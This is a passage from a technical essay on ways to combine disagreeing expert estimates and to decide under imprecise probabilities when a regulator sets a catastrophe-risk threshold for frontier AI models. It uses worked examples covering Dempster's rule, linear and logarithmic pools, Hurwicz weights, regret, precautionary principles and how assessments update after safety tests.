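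*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that discounting does not fix the rule itself when conflict remains high, and that any limit on acceptable conflict is somewhat arbitrary. The size of the discount does affect the answer. With a discount of 0.01%, the three kinds of harm get about a third each, but with any discount of 1% or more, moderate harm gets less than 0.02. It is hard to imagine an expert on AI catastrophes who deserves a discount smaller than 1%.

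A stronger objection is that the rescaled result looks more settled than it is. With the 10% discount, the analyst discards about 0.81 of the mass as conflict, but the rescaled result assigns only 0.05 to ignorance.

Small changes also partly fix the logarithmic pool. If each expert replaces the zero with 0.0001 and subtracts that amount from the outcome they consider most likely, the pool gives each kind of harm a probability of about a third. However, the result then depends on how the regulator groups the outcomes. If the regulator asks only about "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the pooled probability of a catastrophe falls from 33% to 9%, although neither expert has changed their mind. The linear pool gives 49.5% either way. This seems a good reason to prefer the linear pool for a legal limit on one defined harm, since a company could otherwise benefit from how the outcomes are grouped.

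### Keeping the conflict in the result

Ronald Yager's rule follows the same steps as Dempster's, except that it moves the conflicting mass K to the whole set of outcomes instead of discarding it, so it treats disagreement as ignorance. In the undiscounted example, moderate harm keeps a mass of 0.0001 and the other 0.9999 goes to "negligible, moderate or catastrophic". The belief in a catastrophe is 0 and its plausibility is 0.9999.

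Dubois and Prade's rule is more selective. *Reasoning with random sets* (2024) explains that they took conflict as a sign that some source is unreliable. When two focal sets have no outcome in common, their rule therefore assigns the product of their masses to their union. The 0.9801 goes to "negligible or catastrophic", which keeps each expert's main view without deciding who was right. A catastrophe then has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.99.

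| Rule | Negligible | Moderate | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dempster | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dempster, after a 10% discount | 0.47 to 0.52 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.47 to 0.52 |
| Yager | 0 to 0.9999 | 0.0001 to 1 | 0 to 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 to 0.99 | 0.0001 to 0.02 | 0 to 0.99 |

The ranges run from belief to plausibility. Dubois and Prade's rule looks better than Yager's here because it keeps the one thing the experts agreed on, that moderate harm is unlikely. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) calls their rule a reasonable trade-off between precision and reliability.

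The advantage disappears if the regulator asks only whether p is above θ. With two outcomes, any conflict is between "within the limit" and "above the limit", and their union is the whole set, so the two rules give the same result. Suppose one expert assigns 0.8 to "within the limit", another assigns 0.7 to "above the limit", and each assigns the rest to ignorance. The conflict is 0.56. Under both rules, the belief that the model complies is 0.24, the belief that it exceeds the limit is 0.14, and 0.62 is ignorance. Dempster's rule would rescale these to 0.55, 0.32 and 0.14, which makes the model look more likely than not to comply.

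K is a poor measure of disagreement on its own. If two experts both give 0.5 to "within the limit" and 0.5 to "above the limit", they agree completely, but half of the products are in conflict, so K is 0.5. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* calls the conflict from combining an opinion with itself "auto-conflict". To measure how far experts disagree, a regulator should compare their opinions directly.

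In possibility theory, the optimist's grades for negligible, moderate and catastrophic harm could be 1, 0.01 and 0, and the pessimist's 0, 0.01 and 1. The maximum rule makes negligible and catastrophic harm both fully possible and leaves moderate harm at 0.01. The necessity of every outcome is then 0, so the regulator can see that the experts have not settled on any of them. The minimum rule gives 0, 0.01 and 0. Rescaling the highest grade to 1 makes moderate harm the only possible outcome, which is Zadeh's result again. Bychkova and colleagues claim that possibility theory resolves the paradox and state the minimum rule, but the grades they report come from the maximum rule.

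### Counting the same evidence twice

Dempster's rule can also mislead when experts agree. Suppose two experts each put 0.6 on "safe" and 0.4 on ignorance. Their combined mass on ignorance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the belief that the model is safe is

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

If the experts studied the model separately, each adds support, so the increase makes sense. If both read the same test report, there is only one piece of evidence and the belief should stay at 0.6. Combining the beliefs of five people who had all read that report would wrongly raise it to 0.99.

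In Shafer's comparison with witnesses, a claim has support if at least one of two witnesses is reliable, and each is reliable with probability 0.6. If their reliability is independent, the probability that at least one is reliable is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. If the dependence is unknown, the Fréchet bounds allow anything from 0.6 to 1. The probability is 0.6 when the witnesses are reliable in exactly the same circumstances, as they would be if both accounts depended entirely on one report.

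Denœux explains the requirement as never counting an elementary piece of evidence twice. He notes that this is often hard to check, because analysts may know that two experts share some experience without being able to describe how it affects their opinions. He proposes a "cautious rule" for reliable sources that may overlap. The rule is idempotent (combining an opinion with itself leaves it unchanged), so the two experts' 0.6 stays at 0.6. If one gave 0.6 and the other 0.7, the cautious rule would give 0.7 and Dempster's would give 0.88.

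The linear and logarithmic pools are also idempotent, so pooling copies of an opinion doesn't make the result more confident. But they give agreement too little weight when the evidence is independent. Two independent investigations that each support safety to degree 0.6 should count for more than one, but their average is still 0.6. Copies can also outweigh the other opinions in a pool. If four of five equally weighted experts rely on the same benchmark, that benchmark has 80% of the weight.

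Experts on frontier AI are likely to share much of their evidence, since they read the same system cards and benchmark results. Delphi studies deliberately add to this overlap by showing experts each other's reasons. The five simulated experts in SaferAI's study are an extreme case because one language model played them all. Murray and colleagues gave them different backgrounds and averaged their answers. Averaging is safer here than Dempster's rule, which treats agreement as new evidence. A regulator should use Dempster's rule only for experts who worked separately on different evidence, and such experts are hard to find.

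### Experts with an interest in the result

The rules so far assume that experts answer honestly. But an employee may want their company's model released, and a rival or campaigner may want it stopped. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panelists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. The researchers kept the answers anonymous and reported them only in aggregate, which limits what any one person can gain. This also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether people with similar interests gave similar answers.

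How much one dishonest expert can sway the decision depends on the pooling rule. Suppose nine experts on a panel of ten honestly put p at 0.0003, so the model should pass. Under a linear pool with equal weights, the tenth can block the model by reporting anything above 0.0073. Now suppose the nine put p at 0.002, so the model should fail. The tenth can't get it released under a linear pool, because even a report of 0 only lowers the average to 0.0018. Under a logarithmic pool with equal weights, the tenth could get it released by reporting anything below about 0.000002.

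The linear pool is therefore vulnerable to exaggeration and the logarithmic pool to false reassurance. False reassurance is more worrying when a company has more to gain from a release than anyone else has from preventing it. Dempster's rule is extremely vulnerable to false reassurance, because one expert can eliminate an outcome by giving it a plausibility of 0, whatever the others believe. With unions or Yager's rule, one extreme answer can leave the combined result close to total ignorance.

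The median resists both kinds of manipulation, because one expert can't move it in either example. But it also wouldn't move if an honest expert had discovered a route to harm that the other nine had missed. This is a serious drawback when the danger is new, because the first person to notice it will be in a minority. A Delphi discussion can help by letting that person explain the discovery before everyone revises their answers.

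Cooke's weights don't prevent an expert from answering the test questions carefully to earn a high weight and then distorting the risk estimate, which nobody will be able to check for years.

### A single figure or the spread

The body that applies a threshold could publish one combined figure or everything the experts said. It can compare a single figure with θ and reach a clear verdict. Publishing only the spread would let the company quote the lowest value and critics quote the highest.

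But a combined figure can hide whether experts are unsure or disagree with each other. The linear pool of the optimist and the pessimist is 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495, the same as if both experts were undecided between negligible harm and a catastrophe. Undecided experts need more evidence, but the optimist and the pessimist each think they have enough, so the regulator should first find out why they interpret the evidence differently.

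An interval around the average doesn't necessarily reveal the dispute. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for their 21.5%, but this describes uncertainty about the panel's mean. Suppose that in a panel of 100 experts, half say 1% and half say 41%. Their mean is 21% and the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, so the standard error is

20 ÷ √100 = 2

The 95% interval runs from about 17% to 25%, although no expert gave a figure in that range. Adding more experts from both camps would make the interval narrower.

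Bychkova and colleagues recommend treating conflict as a separate output, since it may result from corrupted data, a divergence between experts or an error in the model. This is good advice for a body that sets risk thresholds, whichever framework it uses. The body could publish each expert's figures and reasons, without names if necessary, along with the evidence that several of them relied on.

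The body would still need a single figure for the trigger, and it should choose the rule for combining estimates before it sees them. With estimates of 0.0001 and 0.005, an official who could choose afterwards between the linear and logarithmic pools would in effect be choosing the verdict. For experts who give probabilities, a linear pool with equal weights is the most defensible default. It gives no extra weight to agreement between people who read the same report, and one expert's estimate of zero can't cancel another's serious warning. An exaggerated estimate could still stop a safe model, so the body should be able to ask any expert whose figure decides the verdict to defend it.

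## What to do when the range straddles the threshold

A range for p that lies wholly below or wholly above θ = 0.001 settles whether p exceeds the threshold. The crude range, from 0.0000001 to 0.01, contains θ, so the regulator needs a further rule for deciding. Economists and statisticians have proposed many such rules, and several try to explain some puzzling choices that Ellsberg described in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

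### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person first chooses between a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. The person then chooses between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow and one that pays $100 if it is black or yellow.

Most of the people Ellsberg asked bet on red in the first choice and on "black or yellow" in the second. The first choice suggests they considered red more likely than black. The second suggests they considered black more likely than red, because yellow wins under both bets in that choice and so can't explain the preference. No single probability of drawing a black ball fits both choices, and together they violate Savage's sure-thing principle.

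Carelessness alone doesn't explain these choices. Some leading decision theorists, including Savage, kept to theirs even after they had seen the conflict and had time to reconsider. A minority preferred the unknown odds both times, which also breaks the principle, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable.

One explanation is that people judge each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. A bet on red has a 1/3 chance, whatever the proportion of black balls, while a bet on black might have none. A bet on "black or yellow" has exactly a 2/3 chance, but the chance for "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3. Someone who compares these minimums makes the same choices as the majority.

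Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to argue against the majority's preferences. In one package, heads gives a person the bet on red and tails gives the bet on "black or yellow". In a second package, heads gives the bet on black and tails gives the bet on "red or yellow". Whatever colour comes out of the urn, each package wins with a probability of 1/2, so the two are equally good. But the first package consists of the two bets that the majority preferred, so Raiffa concluded that those preferences can't be right.

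But someone who judges bets by their minimum odds also values both packages at 1/2. The coin removes the dependence on the unknown proportion, which makes the second package worth more than its parts separately. A person can therefore consistently prefer each part of the first package without preferring the whole package.

### Worst case, best case and mixtures

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) derives the worst-case rule from conditions on preferences, as Savage had done for expected utility. It weakens Savage's conditions and adds two. The first, uncertainty aversion, is that a person who finds two acts equally good finds a mixture of them at least as good as either. The second is that mixing two acts with the same sure result, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers. Anyone who meets all the conditions acts as if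 they had a credal set and ranked each act by its lowest expected utility across that set.

To apply the rule to the running example, suppose that releasing the model brings a benefit of 1 and that a catastrophe costs 1,000 (the units are arbitrary). Withholding the model is worth 0. Releasing it is worth

1 − 1,000 × p

This is zero when p = 0.001, so the break-even point is θ. At the bottom of the crude range a release is worth almost 1, and at the top it is worth −9. Under the worst-case rule, the regulator compares −9 with 0 and withholds the model. Under the best-case rule, the regulator compares the highest values, almost 1 and 0, and releases it.

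Each rule uses only one end of the range. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) gives the example of one action worth between 4.8 and 6 and another worth between 4.7 and 950. The worst-case rule favours the first action, which gives up a possible gain of more than 900 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1.

Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951, which is to mix the two ends:

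value = α × worst + (1 − α) × best

The pessimism weight α is the share of weight that the decision-maker gives to the worse end of the range. Releasing the model is worth about 1 − 10α, which is above zero only if α is below 0.1. A release is therefore justified only if the regulator gives more than 90% of the weight to the optimistic end.

Ellsberg's own rule averages the worst case and a best estimate, weighting the estimate by the decision-maker's confidence in it. If the regulator's best estimate spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of p, releasing the model has an expected value of about 0.13. The worst case is a loss of 9, so the regulator would need about 98.6% confidence in the estimate to release the model.

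Under Hurwicz's rule, release is harder to justify with the graded evidence than with the crude range. Because the graded evidence has a mass of 0.1 on total ignorance, the mean of p could be as high as 0.103, so a release is worth between about −102 and 1. Release is then justified only if the pessimism weight is below 1%.

### Regret, and the option of testing first

Savage suggested in 1951 that people might instead minimise the largest regret they could face. An option's regret is how much less it is worth than the best option available in the same circumstances. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) extends this to sets of probabilities, where an option's regret is the largest expected gain a decision-maker could miss by choosing it.

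If the regulator releases the model and p is 0.01, the regret is 9. If the regulator withholds it and p is at the bottom of the crude range, the regret is about 1, which is the lost benefit. The regulator therefore minimises the largest regret by withholding the model, as it would under the worst-case rule.

The two rules give different answers when the regulator can test the model first. Suppose a test costs 0.1 and reveals p exactly, and the regulator then releases the model only if p is below θ.

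| Option | Value if p = 0.0000001 | Value if p = 0.01 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | −9 | 9 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Test first | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Testing has by far the smallest regret. Under the worst-case rule the regulator still withholds the model, because a test might only confirm that the model is too dangerous, wasting the 0.1. It would do so even if the test cost 0.001. A rule that never justifies paying for information, however cheap and decisive, seems a poor guide for a regulator whose main difficulty is lack of information. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, notes that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has also argued against the worst-case rule for decisions taken in several steps.

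The objection weakens as soon as there is some evidence of safety. In the graded evidence, a mass of 0.6 lies on values of p no higher than 0.0001, where a release is worth at least 0.9. The lowest expected value of testing first is therefore

0.6 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.44

This is better than 0, so a regulator who follows the worst-case rule would now pay for the test.

Testing also makes the pessimism weight less important. With the crude range, officials using Hurwicz's rule would release the model if the weight is below about 1%, test it if the weight is between about 1% and 90%, and withhold it if the weight is higher. Officials who disagree widely about how cautious to be could therefore still agree to test. No real test reveals p exactly. But minimax regret would justify giving up almost 1 for a perfect test, so a much less informative one could still be worth 0.1.

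Regret has a serious defect of its own, because a company can turn a refusal into an approval by adding a reckless proposal that nobody would accept. Suppose testing is impossible, and the company also proposes to release the model ten times as widely, with ten times the benefit and ten times the possible harm. The wider release is worth about 10 at the bottom of the range and −90 at the top. The largest regret from withholding the model rises to about 10, because the regulator might miss the benefit of the wider release. The largest regret from the ordinary release stays at 9, so the regulator now chooses the ordinary release.

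Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, gives a similar example with company shares and describes a result that excludes such reversals. Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz required that a choice not depend on unchosen options, on the names of options and circumstances, or on whether one circumstance is split into two identical ones. They also required that nobody choose an option that is worse in some circumstances and better in none. Under total ignorance, these requirements and some technical assumptions imply that a choice can depend only on the best and worst result of each option. Denœux considers this a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule, though it does not determine which weight to use.

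### Rules that allow more than one answer

All the rules so far produce a ranking even when the evidence doesn't support one. Isaac Levi's E-admissibility rule only excludes options. It allows an option if at least one distribution in the credal set gives it the highest expected value. With the crude range, it allows the regulator either to release the model or to withhold it.

It also allows testing first. The three priors from the discussion of single probabilities are all in the credal set, and a different option is best under each.

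| Probability spread evenly over | Release | Withhold | Test first | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | −4 | 0 | −0.05 | Withhold |
| logarithm of p | 0.13 | 0 | 0.61 | Test first |
| years between events (1/p) | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | Release |

E-admissibility can exclude the option that the worst-case rule favours. Troffaes gives the example of bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. The bets include one that pays 3 for heads and 2 for tails, one that pays nothing for heads and 4 for tails, and one that pays 2.35 either way. The worst-case rule favours the sure 2.35, because the first of these bets could be worth as little as 2.28 and the second as little as 1.2. But the sure payment is not the best choice under any probability, because the first bet is worth at least 2.4 if the probability of heads is 40% or more, and the second is worth more than 2.4 if it is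 lower. The sure payment is never far from the best, though, and a cautious regulator may value that more than Levi did.

Interval dominance excludes an option only if its highest value is below the lowest value of another option. It is easy to calculate but too permissive. In the earlier case, an old and a new model are each known only by the crude range. If both bring the same benefit and the new one is certainly more dangerous, both releases are still worth between about −9 and 1, so interval dominance allows either. Walley's rule of maximality compares options under the same distribution and would exclude the new model, since the old one is better under every distribution in the set.

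These three rules leave fewer options as the evidence improves, which Troffaes counts in their favour. When the evidence doesn't settle the choice, they leave it open, but a trigger has to oblige somebody to act. If both verdicts are allowed, an official could approve one company's model for release and block a rival's identical one. A company could also benefit from leaving the range wide, because a range that straddles the threshold never rules out a release. Levi let people choose among the admissible options on other grounds, such as the worst case. For a regulator, that second step would decide most of the difficult cases.

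### Converting the evidence at the last moment

Smets, as mentioned earlier, converted belief functions into ordinary probabilities for decisions. He called the result the pignistic probability, from the Latin word for a wager. It divides each focal set's mass equally among the outcomes in the set:

probability of x = sum of m(E) ÷ (number of outcomes in E), over all focal sets E that contain x

For the murder witness, the pignistic probability of a man is 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.85. Smets accepted this figure for betting but rejected it as a degree of belief. Denœux explains that Smets required a weighted average of two mass functions to convert to the same weighted average of their probabilities, and only equal division does this.

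The last step thus relies on the principle of indifference again and has the same problem as before. For the crude range, the verdict depends on whether the regulator divides the mass equally over p or over its logarithm. Smets replied that the decision-maker must choose a "betting frame", the list of outcomes to divide the mass among, but Denœux points out that there isn't always a clear basis for choosing one. Depending on how the list is refined, an option's pignistic value can fall anywhere between its worst and best expected values. Choosing the frame can therefore have the same effect as choosing a pessimism weight, but it is much harder for outsiders to notice.

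Possibility theory has a cautious rule that needs no averages. It grades how satisfactory each result is on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the possibilities, and a bad result counts against an option only as far as it is possible:

value = min over all p of max(1 − π(p), satisfaction at p)

Suppose a release has a satisfaction of 1 if p is at most θ and 0 otherwise. In the graded evidence, values above θ have a possibility of at most 0.4, so a release is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The regulator releases the model if withholding it has a satisfaction of 0.5, but withholds it if that satisfaction is 0.7. In the crude evidence, values above θ are fully possible, so a release is worth 0 and the regulator withholds the model either way.

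This treats the graded evidence far more leniently than a worst expected value of −102 does. Like a limit on plausibility, it is lenient because it ignores how far p might exceed θ. Somebody must also decide whether "withholding is half satisfactory" ranks above or below "danger is 0.4 possible", and few officials could defend an answer. A rule based on expected values is safer for catastrophes that differ greatly in size.

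### Who should set the pessimism weight

Dubois and Guyonnet accept that a decision eventually requires a single number, and that choosing it involves the decision-maker's attitude to ignorance. They object to the ordinary Bayesian practice of choosing a distribution for every poorly known input at the start, while people are still gathering evidence and no decision is at stake. Savage's theory doesn't require this, since his theorem is about choices between acts. Dubois and Guyonnet therefore carry the ranges through the whole calculation and apply a pessimism weight at the end, when nobody can collect more evidence.

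In their drinking-water example, the probability that the risk was within the limit lay between 62% and 100%. They gave the pessimistic end a weight of 2/3 and obtained a "confidence index" of 80%. Applying the same weights directly to the two percentages would have given about 75%. They got 80% because they first took the weighted average of the ends of each focal interval and then counted how many of these averages were within the limit.

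The order of these steps can matter more than the weight. For the graded evidence in the running example, averaging the ends of each range first gives an index of 60%, while averaging the belief of 0.6 and the plausibility of 1 gives 73%. A regulator that uses an index would therefore have to specify the order as well as the weight. The mean of p is the same in either order, which is another reason to compare the mean with θ.

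When a range spans several factors of ten, a weight that sounds moderate is nearly as strict as the worst case. With a weight of 2/3, the crude range gives a mean of about 0.0067, almost seven times θ. Even a weight of 0.2 gives 0.002, twice θ. Applying the weight to the logarithm of p would let the model pass with any weight below 0.8, but would understate the expected harm, which is proportional to p. An official who wants a real compromise has to consider weights of a few percent, which may be hard to defend in public.

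One can read the weight as a subjective probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly. A weight of 0.1 then means acting as if there were a 10% chance that p is at the top of its range. A Bayesian could fairly say that this is a prior after all, but it is a single number that everybody can see, and the same number can apply to every company.

The weight is therefore a policy choice, much like θ. Denœux mentions a proposal to calculate it from how unspecific the evidence is, but considers the proposal weakly justified. Analysts should defend the endpoints, but they have no special authority to set the weight either. Companies are the worst candidates to set it. Gasiola and colleagues call the choice of a method for quantifying risk political, and warn that AI systems could end up in too low a risk class if providers make that choice. They found that the European Commission had not yet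 specified a method for the AI Act, which leaves room for providers to choose one.

The legislature, or a regulator answerable to it, should therefore set the pessimism weight and θ together, before seeing any company's estimate. If θ already includes a margin for poor evidence, a high weight would count the same caution twice. No weight is needed to choose between two options when one is better at both ends of the range, because that option is better under every weight.

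### Precautionary principles

Regulators rarely mention pessimism weights, but many invoke a precautionary principle. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) traces it through international treaties since the 1980s. In general terms, the principle is that when an activity can lead to a catastrophe for health or the environment, people should take measures to prevent it even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect.

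This wording fits several decision rules. The weak reading is that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing, which even a Bayesian would accept, and the strong reading is that the regulator should base its decision on the worst case. Hurwicz's rule with a high pessimism weight lies between the two.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended the strong reading in 2006, but only under three conditions from John Rawls. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Gardiner also required the feared outcomes to be realistic. The crude range clearly meets the first condition. The second depends on the model. People can probably do without the gain from a slightly better chatbot, but not the gain from a model that greatly speeds up vaccine development.

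Daniel Steel, another defender, made proportionality central in a 2015 book. His version rules out any precaution that the same principle would forbid because of its side effects, and among effective precautions it prefers the one that sacrifices the least. Testing first fits this version well because it prevents most of the harm while giving up a tenth of the benefit.

EU law combines both ideas. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann reads the Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, as precaution in practice. For high-risk systems, the Act requires providers to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, as British nuclear operators must do between their two thresholds. The Act sets no numerical limits for harms to fundamental rights, so it does not settle how to treat a range that straddles one.

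Other critics doubt that any precautionary principle can be a consistent decision rule. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) used two theorems to argue that no version satisfies a set of reasonable requirements for decisions that may be fatal, but Boyer-Kassem disputes the argument. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2019) proved further impossibility results for two plausible versions. These results show how hard it is to reconcile the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

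A regulator who always prefers the lower probability of catastrophe would have to withhold a hugely beneficial model that had a one in ten million chance of causing one. To avoid this, the regulator might ignore any increase below 0.0001. But that would bring back risk creep, in which many small increases pass even though the regulator would refuse a single model that added the same total risk.

Expected-value rules avoid this trap because they accept a trade-off from the start, here 1,000 to 1. Caution enters only through the pessimism weight and the choice of θ. People who think no benefit could justify a risk of mass death will find that too weak, but they would also have to reject θ = 0.001, or any other threshold above zero. Ahteensuu (2007) distinguishes objections to the principle from objections to particular uses of it, and concludes that its critics still have to make their case.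 For AI, the objections to particular uses seem stronger.

### Harms from withholding

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle paralyses those who follow it. Every option, including regulation, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky actions rules out every option. People can act on the principle only by overlooking some of the risks.

The running example has so far given withholding a value of exactly 0, which ignores the harm that withholding can cause. A withheld model might have found weaknesses in hospital software before attackers did, or helped to contain an epidemic. A less careful developer might also fill the gap in the market. Suppose withholding the model leads to a catastrophe of the same size with yearly probability q, and the regulator knows only an upper limit on q. The worst-case value of withholding is then −1,000 times that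 limit, compared with −9 for release. Under the worst-case rule, the regulator still withholds the model if the limit is 0.005, which gives −5, but releases it if the limit is 0.02, which gives −20.

The worst-case rule therefore still produces a decision, but the decision favours whichever side can describe the worse outcome for the other's option. Companies have a strong incentive to describe frightening consequences of delay. Steel's requirement of consistency limits this by holding both sides to the same standard. If the regulator asks for a described route to harm and some evidence before accepting 0.01 as the upper limit for p, the company must provide the same for q. The European Commission also requires precautionary measures to be based on an examination of the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, and to remain open to review.

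The two harms are asymmetric in one way, because a regulator can release a withheld model next year but can't recall one whose weights anyone has been able to download. This favours withholding or testing when the delay is short. But delay can also do irreversible harm, since people may die in the meantime for want of a treatment.

### Ranges wide enough to forbid anything

If ignorance counts against a model, an assessor can block any model by claiming to know nothing. When the lower end of the range is negligible, Hurwicz's rule allows release only if the pessimism weight is below about θ divided by the upper end.

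| Evidence | Upper end for the mean of p | Release only if the pessimism weight is below |
|---|---|---|
| Crude range | 0.01 | 10% |
| Graded evidence | 0.103 | 1% |
| Total ignorance | 1 | 0.1% |

The same reasoning could forbid a new toaster, since nobody can prove that its yearly probability of killing 50 people is below 0.001. But millions of similar appliances have been in use for decades, and this evidence makes an upper end of 1 absurd. Gardiner's condition that the feared outcome be realistic similarly requires reasons for including a high value in the range.

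For frontier AI this reply has less force, because analysts have good reason to think they may have missed a route to harm. A regulator who wants to tolerate some of this ignorance could limit the plausibility that p exceeds θ instead of limiting the highest mean, but this has the drawback already mentioned.

The regulator should also consider who can narrow the range. If a company can do so by testing its safeguards more thoroughly, a strict rule gives it a reason to run the tests, while a lenient one would reward it for skipping them. But much of the width in the running example comes from uncertainty about the number of capable attackers, and governments hold most of the intelligence about them. A strict rule would punish the company for not knowing something it cannot find out, unless the government supplies its own estimate of that number.

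## How each framework learns from new tests

In the earlier example, it looked attractive to test first, partly because the imaginary test revealed p exactly. Real tests provide only partial evidence about p, and the frameworks use this evidence differently. Each has at least one conditioning rule, which determines how an assessor should revise a judgement after learning something new.

### The conditioning rules

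Someone with a single probability uses Bayes' rule:

P(A given B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ÷ P(B)

Let f be the probability that a model's safeguards fail in one trial attack. (f is only one of the factors that make up p, so a limit on f is not yet a limit on p.) Suppose an assessor considers f = 0.0002 and f = 0.002 equally likely, and evaluators then run 1,000 trials without a failure. The probability of such a clean run is 0.819 if f is 0.0002 and 0.135 if f is 0.002. The probability of the lower value therefore rises from 0.5 to

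0.819 ÷ (0.819 + 0.135) ≈ 0.86

and the mean of f falls from 0.0011 to about 0.00045.

Under the generalised Bayes rule, someone with a credal set applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set and reports the lowest and highest results. If the assessor can say only that f = 0.002 has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the mean of f starts between 0.0004 and 0.0018. After the clean run, it lies between 0.0002 and 0.0013.

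Dempster's conditioning, the usual rule for belief functions, keeps the part of each focal set that agrees with the new information and rescales the masses:

Pl(A given B) = Pl(A and B) ÷ Pl(B)

Suppose a regulator with the graded evidence learns that p is at least 0.0002. This rules out the narrow range, which had a mass of 0.6. Dividing the remaining masses of 0.3 and 0.1 by their sum, 0.4, gives 0.75 for the range from 0.0002 to 0.01 and 0.25 for the range from 0.0002 to 1. The plausibility that p exceeds 0.01 rises from 0.1 to 0.25.

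Possibility theory has an ordinal and a numerical rule for updating on new tests. The ordinal rule, which Cuzzolin gives, raises the highest remaining grade to 1 and leaves the lower ones unchanged, so values of p above 0.01 keep their grade of 0.1. The numerical rule divides every remaining grade by the highest, so those values get 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, the same result as Dempster's conditioning.

*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) uses an old puzzle to show how much the choice of updating rule matters. One of three prisoners, A, B and C, has been chosen at random for parole. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will not receive it, and the guard truthfully names B. Nobody knows how the guard would choose between B and C if A were the one chosen for parole.

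Dempster's conditioning raises A's chance from 1/3 to 1/2, and would have done the same if the guard had named C. This exposes A to a sure loss. Before the guard speaks, A would sell a $1 ticket on A's own parole for 40 cents. Afterwards, A would buy it back for 45 cents, losing 5 cents whoever receives parole. The generalised Bayes rule puts A's chance between 0 and 1/2. It never causes a sure loss of this kind, but has a different weakness.

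### Ignorance that no test can reduce

Under the generalised Bayes rule, an assessor who starts with a fully vacuous set of priors never learns anything, a problem known as belief inertia. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) credits Walley with proving this in 1991. The vacuous set contains every prior, including one that puts all its probability on f = 0.9. A thousand clean trials would be extremely unlikely if f were 0.9, but Bayes' rule can't move a prior away from the only value it allows. The same is true of priors that put all their probability on values even closer to 1, so the range for f remains 0 to 1.

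The crude range in the running example has the same problem. As a credal set, it contains a distribution that puts all its probability on p = 0.01, and that distribution would stay in the set even after 10,000 model-years without a catastrophe. A regulator who uses bare intervals therefore needs another way to narrow them, such as rejecting any value that makes the observed results very unlikely.

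A classical confidence limit does this. After N clean trials, the 95% upper limit is the value of f at which a clean run would have had a probability of only 5%:

(1 − f)^N = 0.05, so f ≈ 3 ÷ N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials the limit is about 0.003, and reaching 0.001 takes about 3,000 trials, as with the model-years earlier.

Possibility theory can also learn from a state of total ignorance. Thomas and Houssineau (2024), in *Improving Active Learning with a Bayesian Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty*, multiply each value's grade by the probability of the data given that value, then divide by the highest product. If every value of f starts with a grade of 1, its grade after 1,000 clean trials is (1 − f)^1000. This is 0.37 for f = 0.001 and 0.05 for f = 0.003, the limit given by the rule of three.

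### Walley's constant

Walley's *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996) offers a way to keep the generalised Bayes rule and still learn. His imprecise Dirichlet model uses a large set of priors that all have the same strength, s. After n failures in N trials, the probability that the next trial fails lies between

n ÷ (N + s) and (n + s) ÷ (N + s)

The effect is the same as adding s imaginary trials with unknown results. Counting them all as successes gives the lower end of the range, and counting them all as failures gives the upper end. Before any real trials, the range is 0 to 1, which is right for someone who knows nothing. The set excludes priors that put all their weight on a single value, such as 0.9, because they are far stronger than s allows.

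In Walley's own example, which Lee reproduces, one of six marbles drawn from a bag is red. With s = 2, the probability that the next one is red lies between 1/8 and 3/8. For 1,000 clean trials of a model's safeguards, the range is

0 to 2 ÷ 1,002 ≈ 0.002

About 2,000 trials without a failure bring Walley's upper end down to 0.001. The rule of three requires 3,000, but it gives a confidence limit on f, whereas Walley's upper end is the highest probability that the next trial fails.

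The weak point is the choice of s. Analysts typically set it to 2, but Troffaes, Walter and Kelly found that the upper probability of an event that has not yet occurred then falls too fast (*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, 2013). Their example has four redundant components and 36 recorded failures, none of which involved all four. The analyst began with an upper probability of 0.005 that a failure would involve all four. The 36 records reduce this by a factor of 19 with s = 2, and by a factor of 4.6 with s = 10, to about 0.001, which Troffaes and colleagues consider more reasonable.

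They suggest choosing s by asking how many reassuring observations should halve the upper probability. A regulator could answer that question in public, before seeing any results.

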